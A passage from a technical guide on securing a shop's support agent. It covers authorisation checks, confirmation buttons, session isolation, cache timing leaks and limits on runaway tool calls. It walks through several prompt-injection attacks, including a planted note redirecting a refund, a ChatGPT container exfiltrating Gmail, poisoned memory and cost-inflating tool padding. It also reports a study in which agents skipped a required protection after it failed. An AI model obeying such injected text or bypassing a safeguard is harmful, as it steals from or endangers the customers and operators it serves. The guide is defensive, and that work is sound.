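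Bindings can't help when the bad value comes from the user. In a separate test of the rules, all five unauthorised calls that got through came from a single task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's. ToolFence also did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads each attack over several records. Between 20% and 38% of those attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

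An attacker can also plant a false fact instead of an instruction. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that had two refunds to issue and correctly noted that a third had already gone out. In the attacked run, a tool result falsely stated that the payment processor had returned the third refund. The agent checked the order, amount and payee, found them genuine, and paid the $3,612.59 again. In tests, the paper's auditing model caught 86% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of harmless ones. The shop has a more dependable defence against this attack, because its issue_refund tool subtracts earlier refunds using the payment records rather than the model's account of them.

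### What CaMeL costs, and MetaPermit's alternative

CaMeL also blocked every AgentDojo attack in Li and colleagues' tests, but with Qwen3-max it completed only 43.1% of tasks when no attack was present, compared with 66.3% for the undefended agent. In a timed subset, it took 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence. These figures come from a competitor, whereas CaMeL's developers reported completing 77% of AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL's performance depends heavily on how well the chosen model writes plans.

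*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results. With Qwen3-235B, CaMeL completed 74.0% of AgentDojo's office tasks under attack, compared with 65.2% for the undefended agent. But CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to decide its next action from what it has just read.

MetaPermit checks each tool call without relying on a plan. Before each call, a model answers five multiple-choice questions: whether the user wants an action at all, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the arguments. A fixed policy turns the answers into a verdict. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but her transaction history contains a note with instructions to pay Eve instead. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the tool serves Alice's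 goal, but her request doesn't justify the recipient. MetaPermit therefore denies the payment and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try again with Bob's account.

Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, MetaPermit cut attack success with Qwen3-235B from 26.5% to zero. The agent completed 50.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 62.4% with no defense and 42.2% with CaMeL. The loss was much larger on AgentDyn's shopping tasks, which are closest to the shop's business. Completion there fell from 45.1% to 9.3%.

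MetaPermit applies a fixed policy to answers that can vary from run to run. Ma and colleagues put each of 50 authorisation queries to it 20 times, and the verdict was the same every time for only 42% of them, compared with 32% for a model that simply answered "allow" or "deny". They also state that retrieved text can't affect the first two answers, which depend only on the user's request. Yet when they added an injection aimed at the questions, those answers changed in the attacker's favour in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases, whether because of the injection or by chance. None of the 95 malicious calls in that test got through, because the answers to the last two questions still blocked them. MetaPermit is best treated as a good probabilistic control whose decisions are easy to inspect. A shop whose agent has five tools gains more from a short list of allowed tools and strict limits on their arguments.

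### Asking the user to confirm

Some requests are too ambiguous for any of these checks. Suppose the agent asks Ana, "Shall I cancel it?" and she replies, "Yes please." A model given only her messages can't determine what she agreed to. It could be given the agent's question too, but a planted note may have influenced that question. The program can avoid the problem by showing Ana a button that approves one specific call.

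The program must build the confirmation from the call's actual arguments and the shop's own records. If the model wrote the text, a prompt injection could make the model describe a change of email address as a delivery check. For a refund, Ana should see the item, the amount and the last digits of the card, with a button labelled "Refund €39" instead of "OK". The click goes straight to the server, which runs exactly that call.

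| Tool | Confirmation | What Ana sees |
|---|---|---|
| search_help, get_order | None | – |
| cancel_order | None if she asked to cancel a specific order; otherwise one click | The item, the order date and the link for undoing the cancellation |
| issue_refund | One click | The item, the amount and the card |
| change_email | Fresh authentication, as described earlier | Her current address and an empty field for the new one |

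Asking users to approve every tool call works poorly because people stop reading prompts they see too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test reported by the software company Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

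The testers were approving commands for a coding agent, and a shopper who sees one clear question about money may well do better. But if the shop asked about every tool call, a typical conversation would produce 18 prompts, and Ana would pass 50 prompts during her third conversation. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent proposes, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a single command. So when Ana wants to cancel her lamp order and get a refund, the shop should show one confirmation covering both actions.

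When the tool list refuses a call, the agent should not ask the user to approve it. Otherwise the seller's note could cause every customer who asks where a parcel is to see a question about email addresses. If 500 customers saw it and did as badly as Hyrax's testers, about 430 would approve the call. Ana can still change her address by asking for it herself.

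## Keeping users' sessions apart

A tool list and a confirmation button protect Ana only if everything in her context belongs to her own conversation. The shop handles 20,000 conversations a day on shared servers, many of them at the same time. Anything a server keeps after answering one customer can appear in a reply to another, even without an attacker. Database filters don't prevent this, because the mix-up happens after the database has returned the data for the right customer.

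### Where data can pass between users

The table lists seven places where an agent's software keeps data from one request to the next. Each test uses two test customers, Ana and Ben. The tester puts a random marker, a string that occurs nowhere else, into Ana's data, then searches for it in the agent's replies to Ben and in the context the program assembles for him. The tester searches the context too because the model may read Ana's data without mentioning it.

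| Place | How a leak arises | Key or boundary | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation store | The server opens a chat by its number without checking the owner | Chat number plus the customer number from the credential | Request Ana's chat number as Ben |
| Long-term memory | One store serves everybody, and Ana's note matches Ben's question | Customer number | Save the marker for Ana, then ask about its topic as Ben |
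| Document index | The search returns the closest text, whoever owns it | Owner label on every document, applied during the search | Search as Ben for the exact words of Ana's document |
| Response cache | The program files answers under the question alone | Public answers only | Ask the same question as Ana, then as Ben |
| Provider's prompt cache | A fast reply reveals that someone else sent the same text | Text unique to each session, or a separate cache key | Send one long message as both and compare the counts of cached tokens |
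| Code sandbox | Files remain, or two sandboxes can write to the same service | New sandbox for each session, no shared place to write | Write the marker wherever Ana's sandbox can, then search from Ben's |
| Variables in a worker process | Several requests use one variable | Separate variables for each request | Send thousands of simultaneous requests and cancel some |

### Opening and closing a session

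When Ana signs in, the server must issue a new session identifier (the random string in her cookie), even if she was already chatting anonymously. Otherwise, an attacker who had planted a known identifier in her browser could use it to enter her account after she signed in. Each chat also has a number, which can't serve as a secret because it may appear in web addresses and emails. The server must therefore look up each chat by both its number and the customer number, as get_order does with orders.

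Sessions should expire after a period of inactivity and also after a fixed total time. For the shop, 30 minutes and 12 hours would be reasonable. Expiry protects Ana if she walks away from a shared computer. It should also clear the context, including any hostile text. A customer who returns the next day can still read yesterday's chat on the page, but the program shouldn't feed it to the model.

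Signing out is harder to handle with an agent than on an ordinary website, because a turn may still be running. Suppose Ana asks for a cancellation and signs out while the model is writing the tool call. The program should check before every tool call that the session is still open, and it should discard any confirmation request she hasn't clicked. The page must also delete its own copy of the chat, or Ben may find it when he signs in on the same family computer. A developer can test this by signing out halfway through a turn and signing in as someone else in the same browser.

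### Variables shared between requests

A worker process is one running copy of the server's program. It handles many customers by switching between them while it waits for the model. If a developer creates the list of messages once, when the program starts, instead of once per session, all the process's customers share that list. The agent still works correctly when only one person tests it. But when two customers, Ana and Ben, use it, the program adds Ben's question to the list that already holds Ana's order and address, and the model reads all of it. If the program also keeps Ana's credential in a shared variable, Ben's tool calls may run with her rights.

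ChatGPT had a related failure in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes it to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to reach a cache of user information. The servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the next request on that connection could receive that answer. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but occasionally the type matched and one user received another's data.

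Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new one. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug*, the bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The language model was not involved. The shop can guard against such bugs by storing the customer number in every cached record and checking that it matches the current customer's before using the record. It should also close a connection after a cancelled request instead of returning it to the pool.

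Ordinary testing rarely finds such faults. A bug that affects one turn in 10,000 affects about 12 of the shop's 120,000 daily turns, but a tester who tries 100 turns has only a 1% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 turns. Replacing the model with a stand-in that returns fixed text makes a test of that size practical, and the test can still find the fault because it lies in the surrounding program.

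### Two customers, one cached answer

A response cache stores finished replies so that the program can answer a repeated question without calling the model. Suppose the cache uses the text of the question as its key:

1. At 10:00 Ana asks, "Where is my order?" The cache has no entry, so the agent calls get_order and replies that her lamp will reach 14 Mill Lane on Thursday.
2. The program stores this reply under the key "where is my order?" for one hour.
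3. At 10:05 Ben asks the same question. The program finds the key and sends him Ana's reply, including her address.

Neither the model nor the order service handled Ben's request, so no tool permission could have stopped the leak. If 2,000 customers a day open with this question, spread evenly, about 83 ask it each hour, and 82 of them get the first customer's answer instead of their own.

Adding the customer number to the key stops the leak, but Ana still gets the old answer if she changes the delivery date and asks again at 10:40. The shop should therefore cache a reply only if it opens a conversation and the agent used no tool except search_help. This rule allows caching the reply to "How do I return a lamp?" but not the reply to "Where is my order?" The program should also produce the cached reply from a context without customer details, because the developer's instructions contain Ana's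 first name and Ben would otherwise read "Hi Ana".

Some caches match questions by meaning, so "Has my parcel left yet?" would also return Ana's reply. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that these caches can also leak information through response times, because an unusually fast answer suggests that somebody recently asked something similar. The paper recommends removing private details from a question before the cache looks for a match.

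### Timing leaks from prompt caches

Model providers run a different kind of cache, which stores the intermediate results a model computes for each token it reads. If a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider can reuse those results and compute only the rest. The model still writes a new reply, so Ben never receives Ana's text. But his request runs faster if it begins with the same tokens as hers, so he could time his requests to test a guess about what she sent.

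Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and early October 2024. A victim account sent 5,000 random letters, then an attacker account sent a text with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token of the reply. The researchers compared 250 such times with 250 for new texts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

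An attacker can confirm a guessed prompt more easily than recover an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time but couldn't do it reliably, because one wrong token ends the match and each guess enters the cache, which spoils repeated measurements. They caution that a known template with a few private details filled in might be easier to attack. A support agent's context is much like such a template.

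Providers now isolate customers' accounts better. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* states that only members of the same organisation share a cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also states that organisations do not share caches, and that on some platforms neither do workspaces, which are subdivisions of an account. However, an intermediary can undo this isolation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many providers under its own accounts. The tests ran in November and December 2025, with one model from each of three providers.

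| Provider | Different accounts, direct access | Different OpenRouter users, shared credentials | Different OpenRouter users, own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Every probe that reported a count hit the cache | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of probes hit the cache | No sharing found |

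The Groq and OpenAI results come from the cached-token counts that the providers return with each reply, which are better evidence than timing because timing is noisy. In one of Fahey's tests with a single Groq account, cached requests were slower on average than new ones. Fahey warns that an attacker might reconstruct other users' prompts, but the tests measured only whether a cache hit was detectable. The tests also used random text, and OpenRouter may have changed its system since then.

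The shop is in the same position as the gateway, because it sends every customer's text under its own account. Ben is in a weaker position than Fahey's attacker, since he can only type into a chat and the shop's instructions come first. OpenAI lets a developer set a separate cache key for each customer, which helps prevent this kind of probing, but each customer then needs a separate cached copy of the shared instructions. On most of OpenAI's recent models, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it costs 0.1 times. Over the 24 model calls in a typical conversation, the instructions would cost 1.25 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.55 times the normal price of sending them once, compared with 2.4 times if all customers shared a copy that was already cached.

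A cheaper method is to place a random string directly after the shared instructions and keep it the same throughout the session. A cache hit requires an exact match from the beginning of the prompt, so no text after the string can match another customer's. All customers still share the cached instructions. The program should also remove the cached-token count from anything it sends to the browser.

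### Why document search ignores permission

The shop's search_help tool needs no isolation because its pages are public. Suppose the shop adds an index of past support chats so that the agent can look up what an employee promised. An embedding model converts each chat into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts about similar things, and the search returns the chats whose lists are closest to the question's. Ana asks what the shop agreed to do about her broken lamp, and the closest match is Ben's chat about his. The search has correctly found the most relevant text, but Ana shouldn't have access to it because the chat belongs to Ben.

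Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, combine both conditions. For a question q, a user u and a collection of documents D, a secure search returns

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}.

Here θ is the minimum relevance, and P is a policy that permits or denies each user access to each document. A document that fails either condition never reaches the model.

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, presented tests of this rule in May 2026. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal departments) and gave each 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They then sent 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, to each of four versions of the system. In the two versions without the permission check, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see, while none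 did in the two with it. They also tried 90 prompt injections on each version. These retrieved another tenant's data in 62% and 80% of attempts on the two versions without the check, and in none on the two with it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

The high leak rate is not very surprising, because the probes asked for other tenants' documents by topic and nothing in the unfiltered system distinguished one tenant from another. The absence of leaks under the researchers' rule shows that they implemented it correctly on a small artificial collection with a simplified login. That result depends on a correct login and correct ownership labels. The tests did not cover timing attacks, a compromised server or dishonest administrators. Both researchers work on OGX, the software they tested, although anyone can inspect its code.

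Some databases can't apply the permission check during the search, so the program must search first and discard forbidden results afterwards. This is equally secure, but the search may not return the permitted documents. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the program fetched five times as many passages as it needed before filtering. It found all the right passages in a collection of 100, but only 10% of them in a collection of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. In an index covering 200,000 customers, Ana's few chats would almost never be among the closest results. The shop needs a database that filters during the search, and Arceo and Narsing give pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus as examples.

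### The ChatGPT cross-account flaw

Some agents can write and run code, usually in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, part of a security company, disclosed that ChatGPT's containers could pass data between accounts. They couldn't contact each other directly. But they all needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach one internal package store. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes the attack that this made possible:

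1. The attacker's container attaches hidden instructions to an item in the package store, which lets any container add text.
2. The attacker gives the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that directs ChatGPT to check that item.
3. The victim asks an ordinary question. ChatGPT reads the instructions, fetches email from the victim's connected Gmail account and writes it to the store.
4. ChatGPT answers the question as usual, and the attacker's container collects the email.

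In Check Point's demonstration, the theft took a single turn, but the victim had to accept a prepared prompt or conversation. How much the attack could steal depended on which apps the victim had connected. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has since closed this route.

No session broke out of its container, but all the containers could write to the same service. A package store for sandboxes should be read-only. Every other service that a sandbox can reach needs the same scrutiny, because logs, queues and name lookups can also carry messages. In March, *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), also from Check Point, had described a separate hidden path from ChatGPT's sandbox to the public internet. None of the shop's five tools runs code, so the shop can avoid this problem. If it later adds a tool that does, the program should give each session a new container and destroy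 it when the session ends.

### Shared chats that run code

A customer's browser can also connect two sessions. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account when a signed-in user opened a link to a shared chat. ChatGPT can write small web pages and display them in a restricted frame that can't read the page around it, but the frame could send messages to a maths library on the main page.

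*How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) summarises the remaining steps. The library inserted whatever it received into the main page, which let the attacker add a new, unrestricted frame. A Content Security Policy should have blocked the attacker's script, but it allowed scripts from YouTube, and one of YouTube's services could return text chosen by the attacker as a script. The attacker could then read the victim's private chats and send them out through an image URL. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought "a bit cheap".

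The shop should display replies as text and never run code from a chat. If it lets Ana share a chat with a friend, it should publish a plain copy on a separate domain, where neither of their browsers sends the shop's cookie.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents save notes about a user for later conversations. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that these notes are in effect another searchable database, so they need the same permission check as a document index.

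Even a perfectly separated memory can hold hostile text. Suppose Ana views a product whose title contains an instruction to remember that she prefers one seller's goods. The model saves the note, and the session expires. A month later Ana asks for a desk lamp, the program loads her memories, and the agent recommends that seller. The attack no longer depends on the product title, so if 500 customers viewed the product before the shop corrected the title, 500 accounts may still contain the note. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, reports vulnerabilities in ChatGPT that let attackers steal private information from users' memories and make an attack persist.

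The shop can avoid most of this by not saving free text. Its agent needs to remember only a few facts, such as Ana's language and whether she prefers delivery to a pickup point, and each can be a field with a fixed set of values. Ana should be able to view and change these fields in her account. If a company does need free-text notes, the program should accept them only from the user's own messages, delete them after a set time, and record where each came from so that it can find and remove every note that a hostile document produced. A test for poisoned memory needs two sessions, one to plant the instruction and another to check whether the agent still follows it.

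Some developers let an agent learn from all its conversations through one shared memory. Any customer could then write text that the agent reads while serving everyone else. An employee should review each lesson before the shop adds it to the help pages.

### Group chats

A group chat puts several people's text into one context by design. Ji and colleagues tested this risk in a simulated smart home, where the owner could open the front door through the agent and guests could only leave messages. They combined the owner's request to read the messages with a guest's instruction to ignore that request and open the door. The attack often worked, even on a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection.

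If Ana and Ben talk to the shop's agent in one group, whatever it shows Ana also reaches Ben. With E(m) again standing for the set of tenants whose data member m may access, the agent can safely show the group G only

Visible(G) = ⋂ E(m), over all m in G.

This set is empty for Ana and Ben, so the agent can use only search_help. Two managers with access to the same three branches could discuss those branches' orders. If a third manager with access to only one of the branches joins, the set shrinks, but the context still contains records from the other two. The program must then start a new context and hide the earlier messages from the newcomer.

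The program must also know who requested each action. The messaging service must identify the sender of each message, and the program should use only that person's credential and messages when it makes calls and builds the tool list. Ben's text could still influence the arguments of a call that Ana requested, so the program should send the confirmation to Ana privately. The simplest choice for the shop is to answer general questions in the group and send anyone who asks about an order a link to a private chat.

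## Stopping runaway chains of tool calls

Isolated sessions and a short tool list still leave the agent free to call a permitted tool hundreds of times in one turn.

### How a chain runs away

The simplest cause is a call that keeps failing. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a study by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A financial company's agent was correcting anomalies in its accounts when it reached a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to repair the record. No attacker was involved, but the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. It averaged over four calls a second,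 faster than a single chain of model calls usually runs, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel. Any limit therefore needs one counter that all the parallel branches share.

Smaller cases may be more typical. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent belonging to Maxio's CEO wasted $1,000 in one weekend.

Retries can multiply calls too. Suppose the payment service stops responding. The network library inside issue_refund makes three attempts before it returns an error, the tool's own code calls the library three times, and the model calls the tool three times. One refund produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, although each developer chose a cautious limit. If 500 customers want refunds during the outage, the payment service receives 13,500 requests when it is least able to handle them.

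Two agents can also keep answering each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone other than the owner started such an exchange. It ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 18 cents at $3 per million. A spending cap would not have stopped so small an expense, and a step limit would not have helped because each message starts a new turn. The shop's email agent could get into a similar loop with a customer's holiday auto-reply. Its program should ignore emails whose headers mark them as automatic, and stop replying in any thread after ten replies until an employee has looked at the thread.

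### What a long turn costs

A long turn costs more than its number of calls suggests, because every model call reads the entire context again. Let B be the number of tokens in the starting context and Δ the number that each step adds, counting both the model's tool call and the result. The first call reads B tokens, the second B + Δ, and the k-th B + (k − 1)Δ. Adding up n calls gives

nB + Δ(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = nB + Δn(n − 1)/2.

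The second term grows with the square of n. The table uses B = 3,000, Δ = 1,500 and an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens. Its last column applies the OpenAI cache prices from the previous section.

| Model calls in the turn | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21,000 | $0.06 | $0.03 |
| 8 | 66,000 | $0.20 | $0.07 |
| 60 | 2,835,000 | $8.51 | $1.17 |
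| 400 | 120,900,000 | $362.70 | $38.35 |

A turn with 60 calls has 15 times as many calls as a typical turn, but the model reads 135 times as many tokens. On the last of the 400 calls, the model would read about 600,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window.

Caching makes the 60-call turn about seven times cheaper, but the cost still grows with the square of n because each call rereads all the earlier text at a tenth of the normal price. Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens, which the formula leaves out and which usually cost more than input tokens.

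In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and check the effect on a small document search. When they added 400 tokens of padding to only the first tool result, each of the next three model calls read about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214.

Removing old results from the context makes Δ smaller, but the agent may need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded on 2 of 12 with each of two providers when the program deleted those results. They succeeded on 10 and 11 when it replaced the results with short summaries written by fixed code. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. Editing an early result also loses the cached copy of everything after it, so it is better for the shop to keep results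 short from the start, as get_order already does by returning only a few fields.

### Text planted to prolong the work

An attacker can deliberately lengthen a turn. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text of ordinary tools. Each altered tool required a segment number and a long, useless list as extra arguments. Each correct call returned a progress notice and a request for the next segment, until the call for the final segment returned the real result. A call with a shortened list returned a request to try again.

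Users usually still got the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% of one benchmark's tasks under attack, compared with 98.1% normally. On another benchmark, the attack increased Mistral Large's average output from 87 tokens to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase among the six models was 66-fold. A limit of 16,384 output tokens did not prevent this because it applied to each model call separately.

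The ratio of 658 is high partly because the baseline is only 87 tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost about 86 cents. The researchers also used a simulated agent and requests that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes a similar attack through a planted skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads. According to Zhang and colleagues, that attack raised token use to six to seven times the normal level in a production-like deployment, which is probably a better guide to what a company would face.

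Zhang and colleagues' own attacks cost a median of about 70 cents a session and up to $3.40, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents. The shop writes its own tools, so an outsider can't alter them, but an instruction in a product title can still lead the agent to make one more lookup. If 500 customers' sessions included such a title and each cost $3.40, the shop would lose $1,700.

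### Limits on a single turn

Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, advises developers not to release an agent until they can name the token ceiling at which it will stop. The shop could start with the limits below. The program enforces them, because telling the model to be brief doesn't always work.

| Limit | Starting value | Main fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
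| Steps | 12 model calls a turn | Any long chain |
| Deadline | 60 seconds a turn, 10 seconds a tool call | Slow or stuck tools |
| Size of a tool result | 2,000 tokens | Padded or oversized results |
| Spending | $0.50 a turn | Steps that cost more than expected |
| Repeated calls | Stop at the third identical failure | A call that can't succeed |

By the formula, twelve calls use 135,000 input tokens, which cost about 41 cents without caching. If the agent hands work to a second agent, both must share the same twelve-step limit. If each agent had its own limit, an agent that started another at every step could lead to 144 more steps.

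Limits that are too low stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against three sets of limits on context size, context growth, tool calls and spending. Every set stopped every attack, but the middle set, which allowed five consecutive rounds of tool calls, also interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, agents with a fixed budget of 10 cents finished 13 of 24 long tasks. In nine of the other 11, they ran out of money after completing nine of ten milestones. Agents that could earn up to 16 cents by reaching verified milestones finished 22 tasks, though the larger budget alone may explain the difference.

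The shop should therefore record the number of steps in ordinary turns before setting a limit. If one harmless turn in 1,000 reaches twelve steps, the limit will interrupt 120 customers a day.

A spending cap is only reliable if the program checks it before each model call. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe how to do this:

1. The program calculates the most that the next call could use, which is its input plus the maximum permitted output.
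2. It reserves that amount from the turn's budget and refuses the call if too little remains.
3. After the call, it charges the actual amount and returns the rest to the budget.

Each call has to reserve its share of the token budget first, so parallel calls can't exceed the cap together, and a retry adds nothing to the budget. Chen and colleagues tested a system built around this method on simulated customer service tasks. When a tool returned 512 KiB of junk, the system used 77% fewer tokens per task than the unprotected agent, which used 912,800. When they injected four fake timeouts, it saved only 5%, mainly because the timeouts had added little to the unprotected agent's token use. Under the heaviest attack with repeated padding, the system used 22.5% fewer tokens, but its agent completed 43% of the tasks, compared with 57% for the unprotected agent.

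Budget settings in a cloud account are not a reliable way to stop a runaway agent. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a consultant who accidentally published an API key. An attacker sent more than 60,000 requests overnight, running up charges far above a $1,400 spending cap. No agent was looping in this case, but these settings would have been no better at stopping one that was.

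The program detects repeated calls by comparing each call's tool, arguments and result with those of earlier steps. It should look back over several steps because an agent can alternate between two failing calls. Any successful change resets the count of repeated calls, since a second get_order is legitimate after a cancellation has changed the order. This check would miss the attack by Zhou and colleagues because the segment number differs in every call, so the step limit would have to stop it.

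These limits are rare in public code. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 randomly chosen repositories for MCP servers and connections and found that 17 had at least one such safeguard and one limited cost. Agents may still have limits elsewhere, because the audit did not cover the applications that run them. The maintainers of one MCP toolkit replied that those applications are responsible for limiting what goes back to the model.

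### Retrying without paying twice

Retries are useful when a fault is brief. To avoid the 27 requests, the shop should let only one layer retry, preferably the tool's code, where a developer can tell which errors are temporary. The tool should retry after a timeout but not after an error such as "this item is already refunded". It waits one second before the second attempt and two before the third, plus a random fraction of a second so that 500 customers' retries don't arrive together. If all three attempts fail, the program removes issue_refund from the model's tools for the rest of the turn.

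After a timeout, the payment service may already have paid Ana. An idempotency key makes it safe to send the request again. It is a unique string that identifies one intended action, however many requests it takes:

1. Ana clicks "Refund €39". The program creates a key for that click and saves it before contacting the payment service.
2. The payment service receives the request, pays €39 and stores the result under the key. The reply gets lost.
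3. The program sends the same request with the same key.
4. The payment service finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

The program must tie the key to Ana's click. If it made a new key for every tool call, a model that called issue_refund again after an error would cause a second payment. The model should not write the key, since it might change a character or reuse an old key for a different refund. The payment service should reject a key it has already seen if the amount is different. Many services delete keys after a day or so, so after that the program has to look up the payment before retrying.

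Some services don't accept such keys. When an action's outcome is unknown, Chen and colleagues' system checks the application's own records. It retries the action if it never happened, keeps the result if it did, and doesn't retry if the records don't show whether it happened.

### The circuit breaker

Step limits apply to one turn at a time, so during an outage every new turn would still use its three attempts on a service that can't respond. A circuit breaker is shared by all customers and records recent failures. The shop gives each tool its own breaker so that a fault in refunds doesn't block order lookups.

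A breaker has three states. When it is closed, calls go through normally. When it is open, the program refuses calls at once. After a pause the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through to test the service. With suitable starting thresholds, the algorithm is:

```
BEFORE a call to the tool
  if state is OPEN and 30 seconds have passed since it opened:
      state = HALF-OPEN; trials = 0; successes = 0
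  if state is OPEN, or state is HALF-OPEN and trials = 3:
      refuse the call
  if state is HALF-OPEN:
      trials = trials + 1

AFTER the call (a timeout counts as a failure)
  if the call began before the last change of state:
      ignore its outcome
  else if state is HALF-OPEN:
      if it failed: state = OPEN
      else: successes = successes + 1
            if successes = 3: state = CLOSED; forget old outcomes
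  else:
      record the outcome
      if 5 of the last 10 outcomes are failures: state = OPEN
```

The breaker counts calls instead of minutes because some tools get few calls. If 1% of the shop's 360,000 daily tool calls are refunds, issue_refund runs two or three times a minute, so a rule that required 20 failures in a minute would never open its breaker.

Only faults in the service should count as failures. If "order not found" counted, anyone could type a few wrong order numbers and shut off get_order for every customer.

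A second breaker can monitor spending. The shop's 120,000 typical turns cost $7,560 a day without caching, or about $5 a minute. A breaker that opened at $50 in any minute would have stopped the accounting agent after about four seconds at its average rate of spending. One customer could also open this breaker on purpose, so the shop needs an allowance for each customer across many turns. An employee can open any breaker by hand during an incident.

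### After a stop

A stop can leave a task half finished. Suppose Ana confirmed both the cancellation and the refund, cancel_order succeeded, and then the refund breaker opened. She now has no lamp and no refund. Checking the plan beforehand, for example against the rule that every cancellation must lead to a refund, can't prevent this, because the plan was correct and the payment service failed.

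The program needs its own record of the actions Ana confirmed, with each one marked as done, not done or unknown. It can then complete the task or reverse it. Completing it is better here, since Ana wanted both actions. The program queues the refund and sends it with the original key when the breaker closes, without calling the model again. Reversing is better when a task makes no sense partly done, such as an exchange for a lamp that has just sold out. The program undoes the completed actions, starting with the latest. An undo can fail too, so it needs a key and an entry in the record. Some actions, such as an email to a seller, can't be undone.

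The program should write the message to Ana from this record, because a model may report that the refund went through even after reading several errors. A suitable message is: "Your lamp order is cancelled. Your €39 refund is delayed. We will send it automatically and email you when it is done." The message also gives her no reason to ask again and start another turn.

If neither completing the task nor reversing it works, an employee takes over and receives Ana's request, the record of actions and the reason for the stop, so Ana doesn't have to explain everything again. If 120 turns a day ended this way and each took five minutes, the shop would need ten hours of staff time a day. During an outage, the system should send a single alert and queue the affected requests, because 500 separate handovers would only delay the repair.

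Sometimes the agent can recover by itself. Chen and colleagues reserve part of the token budget for recovery at the start of each task. All recovery attempts share that reserve, and nothing refills it, so an attacker can't get more tokens by causing more failures. The program gives the model a fresh context built from verified facts, without the text that caused the trouble. Under the three kinds of attack, this raised task completion from 21% to 58%, from 23% to 64%, and from 31% to 55%. A limit that only ends the task therefore leaves customers without results on some tasks that the agent could have completed.

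### Less secure routes after a failure

An agent that works around a failure may skip a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks with a required protection, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made the protection service fail. The agent carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when faults were placed at random. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so a test that checked only the result would have recorded a success.

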